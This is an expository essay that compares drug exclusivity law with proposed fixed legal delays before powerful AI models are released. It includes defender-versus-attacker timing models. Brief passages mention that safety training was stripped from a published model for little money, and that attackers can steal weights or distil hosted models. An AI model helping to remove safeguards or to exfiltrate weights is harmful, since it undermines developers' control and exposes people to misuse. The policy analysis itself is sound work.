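# Fixed legal delays before frontier AI capabilities become public, modelled on drug exclusivity

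## What drug exclusivity is and what an AI release delay would copy

Drug exclusivity is a legal period in which a medicines regulator may not accept or approve certain copies of a newly approved drug. It gives the company that developed the drug some years of sales without competition from cheaper copies. In the United States the basic period for a new active ingredient is five years, and in the European Union it is longer. An AI release delay would also set a fixed period in law, but for a different purpose. For a set time after finishing a powerful capability, a developer could not offer it to the public, or could not publish the model for anyone to download.

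### How a drug and its copies reach the market

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and that it works. It starts with laboratory and animal tests. If the results are good, it asks the FDA for permission to test the drug in people and then runs clinical trials, usually in three phases (Congressional Research Service, *The Hatch-Waxman Act*). The company then files a new drug application containing the reports of all its studies, the proposed label, and a description of how it makes the drug.

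Reviewers have six to ten months to decide once the application is complete, according to the FDA's guide *Step 4*. Physicians and statisticians review the clinical data, pharmacologists review the animal data, and inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated or withheld results. The agency judges the company's evidence and does not test the drug itself. Under the standard in the FDA's *Development & Approval Process*, the drug's benefits must outweigh its known and potential risks for the patients who will take it.

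Producing that evidence is slow and expensive. In *Reconsidering the Rationale for the Duration of Data Exclusivity*, Kimball, Ragavan and Vegas cite estimates of $648 million and $2.7 billion for bringing one drug to market, and say it takes at least six or seven years to get from discovery to sale. The gap reflects a long dispute over what drug development costs. Kimball was an executive at the trade association of American generic drug makers, which has an interest in shorter protection.

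A generic is a copy of an approved drug. Its maker files an "abbreviated" application, which generally leaves out the animal and clinical studies of safety and effectiveness. According to the FDA's *Abbreviated New Drug Application (ANDA)*, the application must instead prove bioequivalence, meaning that the copy delivers the same amount of active ingredient into the bloodstream in the same time as the original. One common test measures this in healthy volunteers. If the copy is bioequivalent, the original's trials count as evidence for both drugs.

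This route dates from the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984. Before then, a generic company had to file a full application. Some could rely on published studies, but others had to prove the safety of a pill chemically identical to one already on sale, and patents on important drugs expired without any company introducing a generic version. The act let generic companies rely on the original company's data, and in return gave the original companies periods of exclusivity and longer patents. It also let generic companies do their testing while a patent was still in force. Earlier that year, a federal appeals court had ruled in *Roche v. Bolar* that such testing infringed the patent.

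### Patents, data exclusivity and market protection

A patent is a property right in an invention. The patent office grants it if the invention is new, useful and not obvious, and the term is ordinarily 20 years from the date of the application. The owner can stop others from making or selling the invention during that time, but must find and sue infringers itself. The patent office judges whether a drug is inventive, separately from the FDA's review of its safety. Companies usually apply for patents long before approval, so the years of trials use up part of the term.

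Data exclusivity starts on the day a drug is approved. For a set number of years, the regulator may not rely on the first company's trial data to approve a copy, so the company does not need to go to court to enforce it. A drug can have a patent, exclusivity, both, or neither, according to the FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions on Patents and Exclusivity*, and the two periods need not overlap.

The main American form of drug exclusivity covers drugs whose active ingredient the FDA has never approved before. The FDA's *Patents and Exclusivity* (2015) explains that the agency cannot even accept a generic application for five years, or for four if the generic company asserts that a patent on the drug is invalid or that its copy does not infringe it. A change to a known drug that needed new clinical trials gets three years of exclusivity, and a drug for a rare disease gets seven. A company that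 studies a drug in children at the FDA's request gets six months added to its existing protection.

The five-year rule only stops rivals from relying on the original maker's studies to win approval. A rival that runs all the animal and clinical studies itself may apply at any time, as the Congressional Research Service's *Proprietary Rights in Pharmaceutical Innovation* noted in 2006. Kimball and colleagues observe that hardly any company does so, because waiting for the period to expire is much cheaper than repeating the trials. The exclusivity for rare diseases is stricter, because it stops the FDA from approving the same drug for the same disease even when the rival submits complete data of its own.

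European law adds a further period, called market protection, in which the regulator may approve a copy of a drug but the copy's maker may not sell it. Under the EU's older rules, known as "8+2+1", data exclusivity lasts eight years from approval and market protection lasts ten, with an eleventh year available for an important new use of the drug. Both periods start at approval, so a generic company can obtain its licence and prepare its product during the last two years of market protection, as the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Understanding data exclusivity and market protection* explains. American law has a comparable two-step rule for biological drugs, which are made from living cells. For four years the FDA may not accept an application for a biosimilar, the biological counterpart of a generic, and for eight more it may not approve one.

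The European Parliament gave final approval to a reform of the EU's drug exclusivity terms on 25 November 2026, and the new law enters into force on 23 December, though most of it applies only from December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from a European network for research on children's medicines. New drugs will get eight years of data protection, the EU's term for data exclusivity, followed by one year of market protection. According to the Council of the EU's *The pharma package*, a drug can get one more year if it meets an unmet medical need or satisfies certain other conditions, such as comparative trials, and another year for an additional use, up to 11 years in all. The Brussels Times' *New EU legislation aims to boost critical medicine supply and cut costs* (2026) reported the same basic terms and maximum on the day of the vote.

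Europa Press' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica, que se aplicará en su mayoría* (2026) reported that one part of the EU's pharmaceutical reform applies at once, a voucher for companies that develop priority antimicrobials. The voucher gives an extra year of protection to any of the company's drugs, and the company may sell it to another firm.

### One invented drug, with dates

Halvorin is a made-up tablet with a new active ingredient and a single patent. This example assumes that the FDA needs two years to review the generic, the figure in the Congressional Research Service's own example, and ignores any patent extension.

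- 3 June 2013: the company applies for a patent on the active ingredient.
- 3 April 2026: after years of trials, it files its new drug application.
- 3 February 2027: the FDA approves Halvorin. Sales begin, and so do the five years of data exclusivity.
- 3 February 2032: the exclusivity ends. A generic company files its application the same day.
- 3 June 2033: the patent expires.
- 3 February 2034: the FDA approves the generic, which goes on sale.

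The five-year exclusivity kept generics off the market for seven years, because the FDA could not begin its review until the five years ended. If the company had applied for its patent in June 2018, the patent would have run until June 2038, and a generic company would have had to wait for it to expire or defeat it in court. A generic company that chose to challenge the patent could have filed its application on 3 February 2031, a year before the exclusivity ended, at the risk of a lawsuit.

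Suppose the EU approves Halvorin on the same day in 2027. The older rules apply, because most of the reform does not take effect until the end of 2028. From 3 February 2035, generic companies may use the trial data. They may sell from 3 February 2037, or a year later if Halvorin earns the extra year. Regulators review the generic during the protected period, so a slow review need not lengthen protection as it does in the United States. Under the new terms, generic sales could have begun on 3 February 2036 at the earliest and 3 February 2038 at the latest.

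### Levels of access to an AI model

A drug goes on sale on a particular day, but a developer can open an AI model to others in stages. With internal use, the narrowest level, only the developer's own staff and systems run the model. Restricted access adds approved customers or agencies. Hosted public access lets anyone sign up to use the model, which stays on the provider's computers. With open weights, the widest level, the developer publishes the model's trained parameters, and anyone can download, run and change them.

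Only the last step, publishing the weights, is irreversible. The provider of a hosted model can monitor its use, cut off a customer, repair the safeguards or withdraw the model. According to Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a developer loses all these controls over downloaded copies. Safety training then gives little protection. Toh and Jain cite work in which researchers stripped it from Llama 2-Chat 70B, which Meta released in 2023, for less than $200 of computing. A safety test of the published model is therefore weak evidence of how altered versions will behave. A delay would postpone these risks, but also the benefits of open weights that Toh and Jain list, including private use on one's own machines, adaptation to poorly served languages, and independent auditing.

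A release delay could sit before public hosted access or before open weights.

During a delay before public hosted access, only an approved group can use the capability. That group could include selected defenders, organisations that get early access so they can fix weaknesses before attackers have the capability. When the delay ends, the model stays on the provider's computers, so the provider can withdraw access if something goes wrong.

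A delay before the release of open weights is milder for most users, who can use the model through its provider from the first day and only have to wait to download it. But once the term ends and the weights are public, nobody can undo a mistake. The delay would also be harder on developers that publish weights but run no hosted service, since they would have to find a host or keep their models from the public for the whole term.

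A law could use both. Suppose a developer finishes testing a model on 3 February 2027, and the law requires six months before public hosted access and a further year before open weights. Approved users could start in February 2027 and the public on 3 August. The developer could publish the weights from 3 August 2028, if it wanted to publish them at all. (These terms are as invented as Halvorin.)

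The government measures that Toh and Jain review use thresholds rather than fixed time periods. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). In the United States, Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set the threshold for reporting duties at 10²⁶. Such measures set a developer's duties as its models grow more capable but, as Toh and Jain observe, barely address who may then obtain the capability. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor the risks and act on them. Toh and Jain propose keeping the most capable models off public download and giving access to vetted organisations.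 Access would then depend on the user and the purpose, whereas under a release delay it would depend on the date.

### The comparison

| | Drug exclusivity | AI release delay |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To reward the cost and risk of developing a drug | To limit harm from a new capability |
| Whom it holds back | Makers of generics and biosimilars | The developer, and the public that would use the model |
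| Who benefits | The original company | People exposed to misuse, and selected defenders, who gain time |
| What starts the period | Approval of the original drug | An event that the law would have to define, such as the end of testing |
| What ends it | A date, after which a US generic still needs FDA review | A date, after which the developer may release but need not |

Drug exclusivity keeps copies of a drug off the market to reward investment in the original, whereas a release delay would keep the AI capability itself from the public to limit harm. A patient with a prescription can buy Halvorin throughout its protected years, though at a high price. During a delay before public hosted access, an ordinary user could not get the AI capability from its developer at any price. The drug company wants a long exclusivity period, but an AI developer that is losing sales would want a short delay.

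A release delay would also have to treat independent rivals differently. Data exclusivity lets in a competitor that repeats all the work itself, because the aim is only to stop free use of the first company's data. A second AI model with the same dangerous capability does the same damage whoever trained it, so a release delay would have to bind every developer that reached the capability. That makes it closer in breadth to a patent, or to the exclusivity for rare-disease drugs, than to the five-year rule.

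In drug law, approval is the stage that keeps an original product from the public to limit harm. The FDA aims to decide within ten months, or six for a priority drug, but it can ask for more studies, and the drug stays off the market until the evidence is good enough. A fixed release delay would have the same purpose as approval but would last for a fixed term, as exclusivity does. A known end date lets people prepare, as European generic makers do when they get their licences before they may sell, but the delay would end whether or not anyone had used the time.

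## How the lengths of drug exclusivity were chosen

In August 1984, American negotiators settled within a few days on five years of exclusivity for drugs with a new active ingredient. Congress set the term for biological drugs at 12 years in 2010, after economists had argued over how long such a drug takes to recoup its cost. The EU's institutions bargained for more than two and a half years over its latest terms, starting from a plan that would have cut exclusivity more than the final agreement did.

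### The American act of 1984

*The History and Political Economy of the Hatch-Waxman Amendments* (Lietzan 2018) traces the act to drug companies' complaint that FDA-required tests used up much of their patent terms. Until 1995 an American patent ran for 17 years from its grant date. In 1981 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that new drugs had about ten years of effective patent life but needed 12 to 19 years to break even and earn a competitive return. The companies also cited the economist Sam Peltzman, who had found that the number of new active ingredients fell from 43 a year to 16 after a 1962 law required proof that drugs worked. Critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962, or that researchers had already made the easier discoveries.

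Robert Kastenmeier, a Democratic congressman, proposed to add the lost time back to the patent, up to seven years. Seven years was the average time from the first human trials to FDA approval in the late 1960s. A revised bill in 1982 also required any extended patent to expire within 27 years of the company's application for it. The 27 years were made up of three for the patent office, seven for trials and FDA review, and 17 for sales under patent.

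The Senate passed Kastenmeier's plan in July 1981, and the major newspapers supported it. Opposition grew over the following winter, led by the generic companies' trade association and the consumer group Public Citizen. They argued that longer patents would raise drug prices and that any responsible company would test its drugs anyway. The association also calculated that the 100 most widely used drugs had gone 16 to 18.5 years without generic competition. Lietzan answers that many of those drugs had no competitor only because generic companies would not pay for the full clinical trials that the law then required.

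On 15 September 1982 the bill's supporters brought it to the House under a fast procedure for uncontroversial bills, which required a two-thirds majority. It won 250 votes, five too few under that procedure but enough to pass under the normal one. By one account, fog at airports kept several supporters away. Engelberg (1999), in *Special Patent Provisions for Pharmaceuticals*, reports the more common explanation, that Henry Waxman and Al Gore gathered the decisive "no" votes. Engelberg was patent counsel to the generic association and negotiated for it in 1984.

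The FDA had meanwhile drafted its own waiting period. Under a proposal that leaked in early 1982, generic companies could have relied on an original drug's trial data 15 years after its approval. FDA officials assumed that a generic company would need two more years for testing and review, for a total of 17 years, the length of a patent. Generic companies objected to the wait, the original drugs' makers objected to any use of their data, and the agency gave up the plan. In 1979 the Senate had passed a different scheme with a seven-year wait, up from the five years its sponsors first proposed.

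### Closed talks and the June draft

In July 1983 Waxman introduced a one-sentence bill to let generic companies file short applications. His staff and the two industries' trade associations then negotiated in private until May 1984. Lietzan argues that the brand-name companies had almost nothing to trade. Their own bill had failed, and they could offer the generic companies only a shorter period without competition, although they had entered the talks to get a longer one.

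The two sides agreed on an outline in January 1984. On 3 May Waxman and Orrin Hatch, the bill's Republican sponsor in the Senate, wrote to the brand-name drug companies' association, threatening to pass the generic provisions without any patent extensions. The association's board endorsed the bill by 22 votes to 12.

Hatch and Waxman presented the result in June as a finished deal. Generics would have to wait ten years if the FDA had approved the new active ingredient between January 1982 and the day the act became law. Drugs approved later would get no data exclusivity. If the FDA had approved a new drug in 1985, a generic company could have relied on its trial data at once, and only patents could have delayed the generic.

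The bill did extend patents, but by much less than Kastenmeier had proposed. A company would get back only half the time it had spent on clinical trials. No extension could exceed five years, and the patent could not run for more than 14 years after the drug's approval. Gerald Mossinghoff, Commissioner of Patents at the time, later called the limits "numbers pulled out of the air". He was not a neutral witness, since he became president of the original companies' association soon after the act passed. But Waxman's own counsel, William Corr, told Lietzan much the same, describing the numbers as "just balancing". An economist involved in the talks passed on some folklore about the 14-year limit. The head of the generic association had supposedly shown a poster at hearings indicating that many leading drugs lasted 14 years before rival brands largely replaced them.

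### The five years added in August

The ten largest members of the original companies' association rejected the June bill. They objected to the use of their trial data and to a clause that let generic companies test a drug while its patent was in force. Their lawyers argued that the testing clause took private property without compensation. The Supreme Court's decision that June in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, on test data that companies submit to regulators, allowed them to make a similar argument about the trial data.

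In the first week of August, with Congress about to leave for the Republican convention, Hatch pressed both sides to settle and mediated the last disputes. The final bill added the five years of exclusivity for a new active ingredient and the three years for a change to a known drug. It also loosened the rules on which patents a company could extend, and lengthened the automatic pause on generic approval during a patent lawsuit from 18 months to 30. According to one participant, Hatch and Edward Kennedy ran the bill to the Senate floor at about two in the morning. The House passed it by 362 votes to 0 on 6 September, and President Reagan signed it on 24 September.

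Neither Lietzan nor Engelberg reports a calculation behind the five years of exclusivity. Lietzan presents them as partly an answer to the constitutional objections. Engelberg calls them "the key to the compromise" and explains why both industries could accept them. The five years plus the usual time for FDA review of a generic would give every new drug, even one without a patent, about seven years of sales without generic competition. In his view, generic companies gave up little because they had no reason to copy a drug until it had built a market and doctors had learned its side effects.

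### Compromise or defeat

The usual view is that the 1984 act benefited both original and generic drug companies. *Patent Term Extensions and the Last Man Standing* (2023) calls it "a grand legislative compromise" that gave original companies longer patents and generic companies a quicker route to market. Durvasula and Ouellette also describe it as a political compromise.

Lietzan argues that the original companies lost outright. She compares each industry's legal position on the day before Reagan signed the law with its position on the day after. In her main example, a drug has nine years of patent left when the FDA approves it. Under the old law, a generic company waited nine years for the patent to expire, spent six years developing and testing its copy, and waited two more for the FDA, so it reached the market in year 17. Under the new law, it could do that work while the patent ran.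 Even if the original company won the full five-year patent extension, the generic arrived in year 14.

Her example assumes that the old law barred generic companies from testing a drug while it was under patent. But an appeals court did not rule this way until April 1984, in *Roche v. Bolar*, five months before the act. Engelberg says that until then, most legal authority and common industry practice treated such testing as lawful. If it was lawful, the generic company in her example could have started selling when the patent expired, in year nine. The act would then have given the original company five extra years instead of taking away three.

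Lietzan's case is stronger on the trial data. Before the act, the FDA treated a company's unpublished trial results as a trade secret indefinitely. Published studies rarely contained enough to replace those results, and at least 100 newer drugs had lost their patents and still had no generic. The act replaced that indefinite protection with five years of exclusivity, so American data exclusivity began as a reduction. Lietzan confines her claim to the law as it stood in September 1984 and does not say that the industry did badly afterwards. According to Engelberg, by 1999 the original companies were reporting record sales and spending more on research than ever.

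### Twelve years for biological drugs

More than 20 years later, Congress considered an approval route for copies of biological drugs, and this time an economic model supported the length of exclusivity. Henry Grabowski, an economist at Duke University, published the model in 2008. It estimates how many years of sales a typical biological drug needs to repay its development costs. Grabowski summarised and defended the model in *Emerging Health Care Competition and Consumer Issues* (2008), a letter to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American competition authority.

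1. Add up the cost of development, with interest on money that the company spent years before the drug went on sale. The interest rate is the industry's cost of capital, meaning the return that investors demand for the risk.
2. Estimate the drug's sales in each year. Grabowski took these from a set of existing biological drugs, leaving out the fifth with the lowest sales. He assumed that from the tenth year after launch, sales would shrink by 3.5 percent a year as newer drugs took over.
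3. Multiply each year's sales by the contribution margin, the share of revenue that remains after the running costs of making and selling the drug.
4. Reduce each year's profit by the cost of capital, since investors value later money less.
5. Count the years until the reduced profits add up to the cost of development.

If C is the cost at launch, S the sales in a given year, m the margin and r the cost of capital, the drug breaks even in the first year T for which

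m·S₁/(1+r) + m·S₂/(1+r)² + … + m·S_T/(1+r)^T ≥ C.

Grabowski's answer was 12.9 to 16.2 years. It depends heavily on the cost of capital, which makes early costs count for more and late profits count for less. At 12.5 percent, a dollar spent 12 years before launch counts as $4.11 at launch, and a dollar earned 12 years after launch as 24 cents.

The first version of the model left out biosimilars. Grabowski and two colleagues added them in December 2008, using assumptions that his main critic had drawn from the Congressional Budget Office. They assumed that biosimilars would take 10 percent of the market in their first year and 35 percent by their fourth, and that the original drug's price would be 20 percent lower in the first year and 40 percent lower by the fourth. The original would then be earning 39 percent of its earlier revenue by the fourth year. Grabowski compared exclusivity periods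 of 12, 14 and 16 years at a 50 percent margin and a 12.5 percent cost of capital, and the drug broke even within 50 years of launch only with 16 years of exclusivity. After trying other values, he concluded that a typical group of drugs would not break even in any reasonable time with less than 12 to 16 years of exclusivity.

The critic, the economist Alex Brill, put different inputs into the same model, including a lower cost of capital and a higher margin, and found that seven years would be enough. The generic manufacturer Teva had paid for his paper. Grabowski replied that Brill had misapplied the budget office's assumptions and used an unrealistic cost of capital. He also objected that the margin came from six of the most successful biotechnology companies, with the top two weighted most heavily. He added that the original model had already left out the weakest-selling products, which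 made the break-even period look shorter than it probably was.

A hypothetical drug shows how much the break-even time depends on those two inputs. Suppose the drug has cost $1 billion to develop by launch, including interest, and has sales of $300 million a year. When biosimilars arrive, its revenue immediately falls to 39 percent of that level and stays there. The table shows how many years after launch the drug breaks even.

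| Cost of capital and margin | No biosimilars | Biosimilars after 7 years | Biosimilars after 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 percent and 50 percent | 15.2 | Never | 26.0 |
| 10 percent and 60 percent | 8.5 | 11.4 | 8.5 |

Seven years of exclusivity would make the investment unprofitable with the first pair of inputs, and even 12 would be barely enough, whereas with the second pair seven years is enough and 12 is generous. The two economists disagreed over roughly this kind of difference, and outsiders can't easily observe either input. Grabowski himself called such calculations "only one guidepost", since future costs, prices and competition could all differ from the past.

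The FTC rejected the whole approach in a June 2009 report, and argued that break-even models offered no guidance for policy. According to Grabowski (2009), in *Emerging Health Care Issues*, the FTC held that biological drugs needed no data exclusivity except in the rare case where a drug had no patent. It expected the original drug to keep 70 to 90 percent of the market after biosimilars arrived, with biosimilars selling at discounts of 10 to 30 percent. An original that matched those discounts would keep between 49 and 81 percent of its revenue, compared with 39 percent under Grabowski's assumptions.

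Grabowski was answering an opponent and may have presented the FTC's case in its most extreme form. Some early evidence supported him. In Germany, biosimilars of one anaemia drug, epoetin alfa, had taken more than half of its market by the end of 2008. He also described exclusivity as an insurance policy. It adds protection only when a drug reaches the market with little patent life left, or when a rival finds a way around the patents. If the FTC was right that patents would hold, a long exclusivity period would seldom make a difference, which weakens the arguments both for and against it.

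The bills before Congress in 2009 offered between five and 12 years of exclusivity, and Congress enacted 12, the shortest period in the range Grabowski had recommended. His model therefore supported the longest option in the bills, but its results were not specific to 12 years, and the companies that wanted 12 had their own reasons. Twelve years is also the longest of the American exclusivities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Drug Pricing and Intellectual Property Law*.

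### The European reform of 2023 to 2026

European rules from 1987 protected an original drug's data for ten years if the drug was a high-technology product and for six years otherwise, though a country could choose ten years for every drug. In 2004 the EU replaced these rules with the 8+2+1 formula, which raised protection to at least ten years in countries that had used six.

In April 2023 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed reversing part of that increase. Drugs would get six years of data exclusivity and two of market protection, a basic total of eight. A company could regain two years, bringing the total back to ten, by launching its drug in every member state, and could earn shorter extensions in other ways. The Commission wanted to use the length of protection to improve access, since some drugs were unaffordable or unavailable in parts of the EU.

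The European Parliament's version of April 2024 raised the Commission's proposed six years of data exclusivity to seven and a half and kept the two years of market protection. The national governments agreed their own position in June 2025 and reached a deal with Parliament on 11 December 2025, according to the Council of the EU. The deal kept data exclusivity at eight years and cut market protection from two years to one. The basic total of nine years is halfway between the old ten and the eight the Commission had proposed.

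Extensions can still bring the total to 11 years, the same maximum as before, so the reform does not change when copies of a drug that receives every extension may go on sale. Supply became a separate duty, and a member state can require a company to provide enough of a protected drug for patients in that country.

The terms did not change between the deal and the final votes. The Brussels Times' *New EU medicine rules promise access boost but raise industry tensions* (2026) reported the same eight years plus one when the governments adopted the package in September 2026. After Parliament's vote in November, the EU published the two laws on 3 December as Regulation 2026/2648 and Directive 2026/2649, as EPTRI notes. Most of their provisions will not apply until December 2028, more than five and a half years after the Commission proposed them. In June 2026, before the votes, ministers were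 already divided over a further extension of drug monopolies in a separate bill, the Biotech Act, according to Euronews' *Drug monopoly extension splits EU ministers in Biotech Act debate* (2026).

### Calculated and bargained numbers

| Number | Where it came from | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-year limit on patent extensions (US bill, 1981) | Average time for trials and FDA review | Failed in the House in 1982 |
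| 15-year wait for generics (FDA draft, 1982) | The 17-year patent term, less two years for the generic's testing and review | Dropped by the FDA |
| Five-year and 14-year limits on patent extensions (US, 1984) | Bargaining | Still law |
| Five years of data exclusivity (US, 1984) | Bargaining, partly to meet constitutional objections | Still law |
| 12 years for biological drugs (US, 2010) | Bargaining, with a disputed model in support | Still law |
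| Eight years plus one (EU, 2026) | Bargaining between the old terms and the Commission's proposal | Applies from December 2028 |

Congress never enacted the exclusivity periods with the clearest arithmetic behind them, and the limits that Mossinghoff considered arbitrary have lasted 42 years. Even the early calculations relied on the 17-year patent term, which Congress had chosen in the nineteenth century for all kinds of inventions.

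Bargained numbers can last because each side fears what it would lose if Congress reopened the deal. At a hearing in June 1984, a congressman said that "delicately balanced compromise" was code for "Keep your damn hands off it", and the head of the generic association agreed. Engelberg found the same attitude 15 years later, when Congress had still not revisited the act because members believed the balance was working. Congress also wrote 12 years into the statute with no provision for regularly recalculating the number using Grabowski's model, or for changing it if the cost of capital fell.

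Lawmakers could not reuse any of these figures for an AI release delay, because a break-even model estimates how long a company must sell without competition to recover its spending, whereas a release delay would stop the company from selling. A calculation for AI would start from the time that selected defenders need to find and repair weaknesses. Lawmakers could still end up bargaining over the length, with developers asking for a shorter delay and security agencies for a longer one. If drug law is a guide, a length written into statute would be slow to change, even after newer models altered how quickly defenders and attackers could work. That is a reason for the legislature to set only an upper limit, and for an agency to set the length in a regulation that it must review on a fixed schedule.

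## What a delay must achieve for defenders

A release delay makes people safer only if selected defenders, such as software maintainers, finish their repairs and get them installed before attackers have the capability. Attackers can wait for the delay to end or find a substitute sooner, such as a rival's model or stolen weights. How long a delay should last therefore depends on how quickly defenders can get repairs installed and how soon attackers could find a substitute.

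### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, made this argument in 2025 in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Her "adaptation buffer" is the time between when people can see that AI will soon have a dangerous capability and when that capability is widely available. Society can use this time to make attacks harder to carry out and easier to survive.

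Toner points out that training the best model costs more each year, but once a model has reached a given level of capability, the cost of matching it drops quickly. She says a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip in a laptop within a couple of years. A government that wanted to keep a given capability from terrorists forever would therefore have to watch more and more people and machines. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. For this reason, she rejects the indefinite restrictions that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had proposed to prevent misuse.

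Among other measures, she suggests using the time to train the operators of critical infrastructure, build the best models' abilities into common defensive software, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. Several of these need no AI. She offers them as a sketch because she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

She gives two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to postpone wide availability, as a release delay would, and she says that delaying open releases by a year or two is close to her own view. The other is to forecast dangerous capabilities earlier, which would let defenders start before a developer had finished the model, without keeping anything from the public.

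Toner does not promise that the buffer will be long enough. Several dangers could arrive within a few years, or infrastructure operators could be very slow to change. A new technique could also make models already released much better at hacking, which a delay on new models would not prevent. Her argument covers misuse by people but not the danger of AI systems escaping human control.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues made a similar case a year earlier in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They argued that controlling who develops and gets AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, so societies should also reduce the harm a capability would cause at a given level of diffusion.

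### Whom a restriction slows down

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, turned the question into a mathematical model. A laboratory has finished an AI model that could help both attackers and defenders, and it can choose among four policies:

- **Controlled access:** the laboratory keeps the model hosted, or gives it only to approved users, with no end date.
- **Defender-first window:** selected defenders get the model at once, and the laboratory publishes the weights when the window ends.
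- **Safeguarded open weights:** the laboratory publishes the weights at once, with default safeguards against misuse.
- **Minimally restricted open weights:** the laboratory publishes them at once with few safeguards.

The defender-first window is the closest of the four to a release delay.

Commey divides the people affected into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal model weights, buy access through intermediaries, use a foreign model, or train a copy on a hosted model's answers (distillation). Opportunistic adversaries have few resources and depend mainly on public access. Distributed defenders, the many independent maintainers and organisations that protect computer systems, often lack the money and methods that sophisticated adversaries use to get around a restriction.

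In the model, each group finds a substitute at a constant rate of λ per year. Its average wait is 1/λ years, and its chance of having a substitute after t years is 1 − e^(−λt). Commey starts with a λ of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, who wait about 13 months on average, and 0.70 for defenders without access, who wait about 17 months.

With those values, sophisticated adversaries have a 61 percent chance of having a substitute after a year of restriction, and the excluded defenders have a 50 percent chance. The restriction has slowed the defenders more, since publishing the model at the start would have raised their chance by 50 percentage points and the adversaries' by 39. But publishing would also have given the capability to opportunistic attackers, who had almost no other way to get it. A delay therefore works better against amateurs than against states. If a hostile state already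 has an equivalent model, a restriction takes nothing away from it and is worth having only if the other misuse and lasting losses it prevents outweigh the loss to defenders.

### The chance that defenders finish first

A window gives selected defenders a head start only if they deploy their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Commey gives the probability as

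P = μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ)).

Selected defenders deploy protection at rate μ, sophisticated adversaries find a substitute at rate λ, and the delay lasts τ years. The probability density for defenders finishing at time t is μe^(−μt), and the chance that adversaries still have no substitute at that time is e^(−λt). Multiplying the two and integrating from 0 to τ gives the chance that defenders finish before both the adversaries and the end of the delay, which is μ/(μ+λ) × [1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ)]. The fraction μ/(μ+λ) is the defenders' chance of finishing first with no time limit. The bracket is the chance that at least one side has finished by the end of the delay.

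Commey's starting value for μ is 2.5, so defenders need 0.4 years on average, or almost five months. With λ = 0.95, the fraction is 2.5/3.45, or 0.72. For a 30-day delay, τ is 0.082 and the bracket is 0.25, so P is about 0.18. For a one-year delay, the bracket is 0.97 and P is about 0.70.

Commey also considers slow defenders and fast adversaries. With μ = 0.5 and λ = 4, defenders need two years on average and adversaries three months. A one-year delay then succeeds with probability 0.11, and no delay, however long, can raise that above 0.5/4.5, or 1/9.

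| Length of delay | P with μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95 | P with μ = 0.5 and λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 90 days | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Six months | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| One year | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Two years | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| No limit | 0.72 | 0.11 |

Lengthening the delay soon adds little to P. P reaches 90 percent of its ceiling when e^(−(μ+λ)τ) falls to 0.1, at τ = ln 10/(μ+λ), which is about eight months for the first pair of rates and six for the second. Further delay can add at most seven percentage points in the first case and one in the second.

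Speeding up defence can raise P more than lengthening the delay. With the first pair of rates and a one-year delay, adding a second year raises P from 0.70 to 0.72, while doubling the defenders' speed raises it to 0.84. With a 30-day delay, the two changes have similar effects, since doubling the delay gives 0.31 and doubling the speed gives 0.33. A law that set a long delay but paid nobody to write or install repairs would waste much of that delay.

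The formula probably overstates the benefit of short delays. Its constant rate implies that defenders could finish in the first week, whereas real repairs go through stages that each take some minimum time. It also describes a single representative deployment and leaves out faulty repairs, uneven installation and leaks. It is too pessimistic in one respect, because it ignores defenders outside the selected group who find their own substitutes during the window.

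### Comparing the four policies

A policy can give defenders a good chance of finishing first and still be a bad choice, because the delay has other costs and benefits. Commey ranks the policies by

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I.

In this formula, b is the benefit of access at each moment, including privacy and competition, and H is the harm from misuse and from attackers' advantage over defenders. The discount rate ρ makes later years count less, and I is a one-time loss, mainly from releasing model weights that nobody can take back.

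With the starting values, the best policy is a defender-first window of 1.72 years. It scores −1.07, narrowly ahead of immediate safeguarded open weights at −1.11. Controlled access scores −1.46 and minimally restricted weights −1.96. The chance of a head start is close to its ceiling well before 1.72 years, but a longer window also postpones opportunistic misuse and the irreversible loss. Commey warns against reading 1.72 years as a recommendation because it is close to the model's two-year maximum.

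Commey then varied 13 inputs together, recalculated the ranking for 2,048 combinations and counted how often each policy came first. Safeguarded open weights came first in 43.6 percent of them, the defender-first window in 31.3 percent, controlled access in 18.3 percent and minimally restricted weights in 6.8 percent. Of the window's 642 wins, 118 were by less than 0.01, which is close to a tie.

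These shares depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. The share of points where controlled access won fell to 7.7 percent with narrower ranges and rose to 32.3 percent with wider ones, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4 percent. Controlled access won at 2.5 percent of the points in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse and at 38.2 percent in the highest quarter.

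Commey describes all the inputs as illustrative assumptions. Nobody has measured how long sophisticated attackers need to obtain an adequate substitute, how long defenders need to install protection once they have access, or how many attackers a public release would enable. Researchers have measured how many months open models trail closed ones, but a particular attacker may need more or less time than that. Like Grabowski's break-even calculation, Commey's model is therefore more useful for showing which numbers a regulator would need than for choosing the length of a delay.

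### The PHP patches of October 2026

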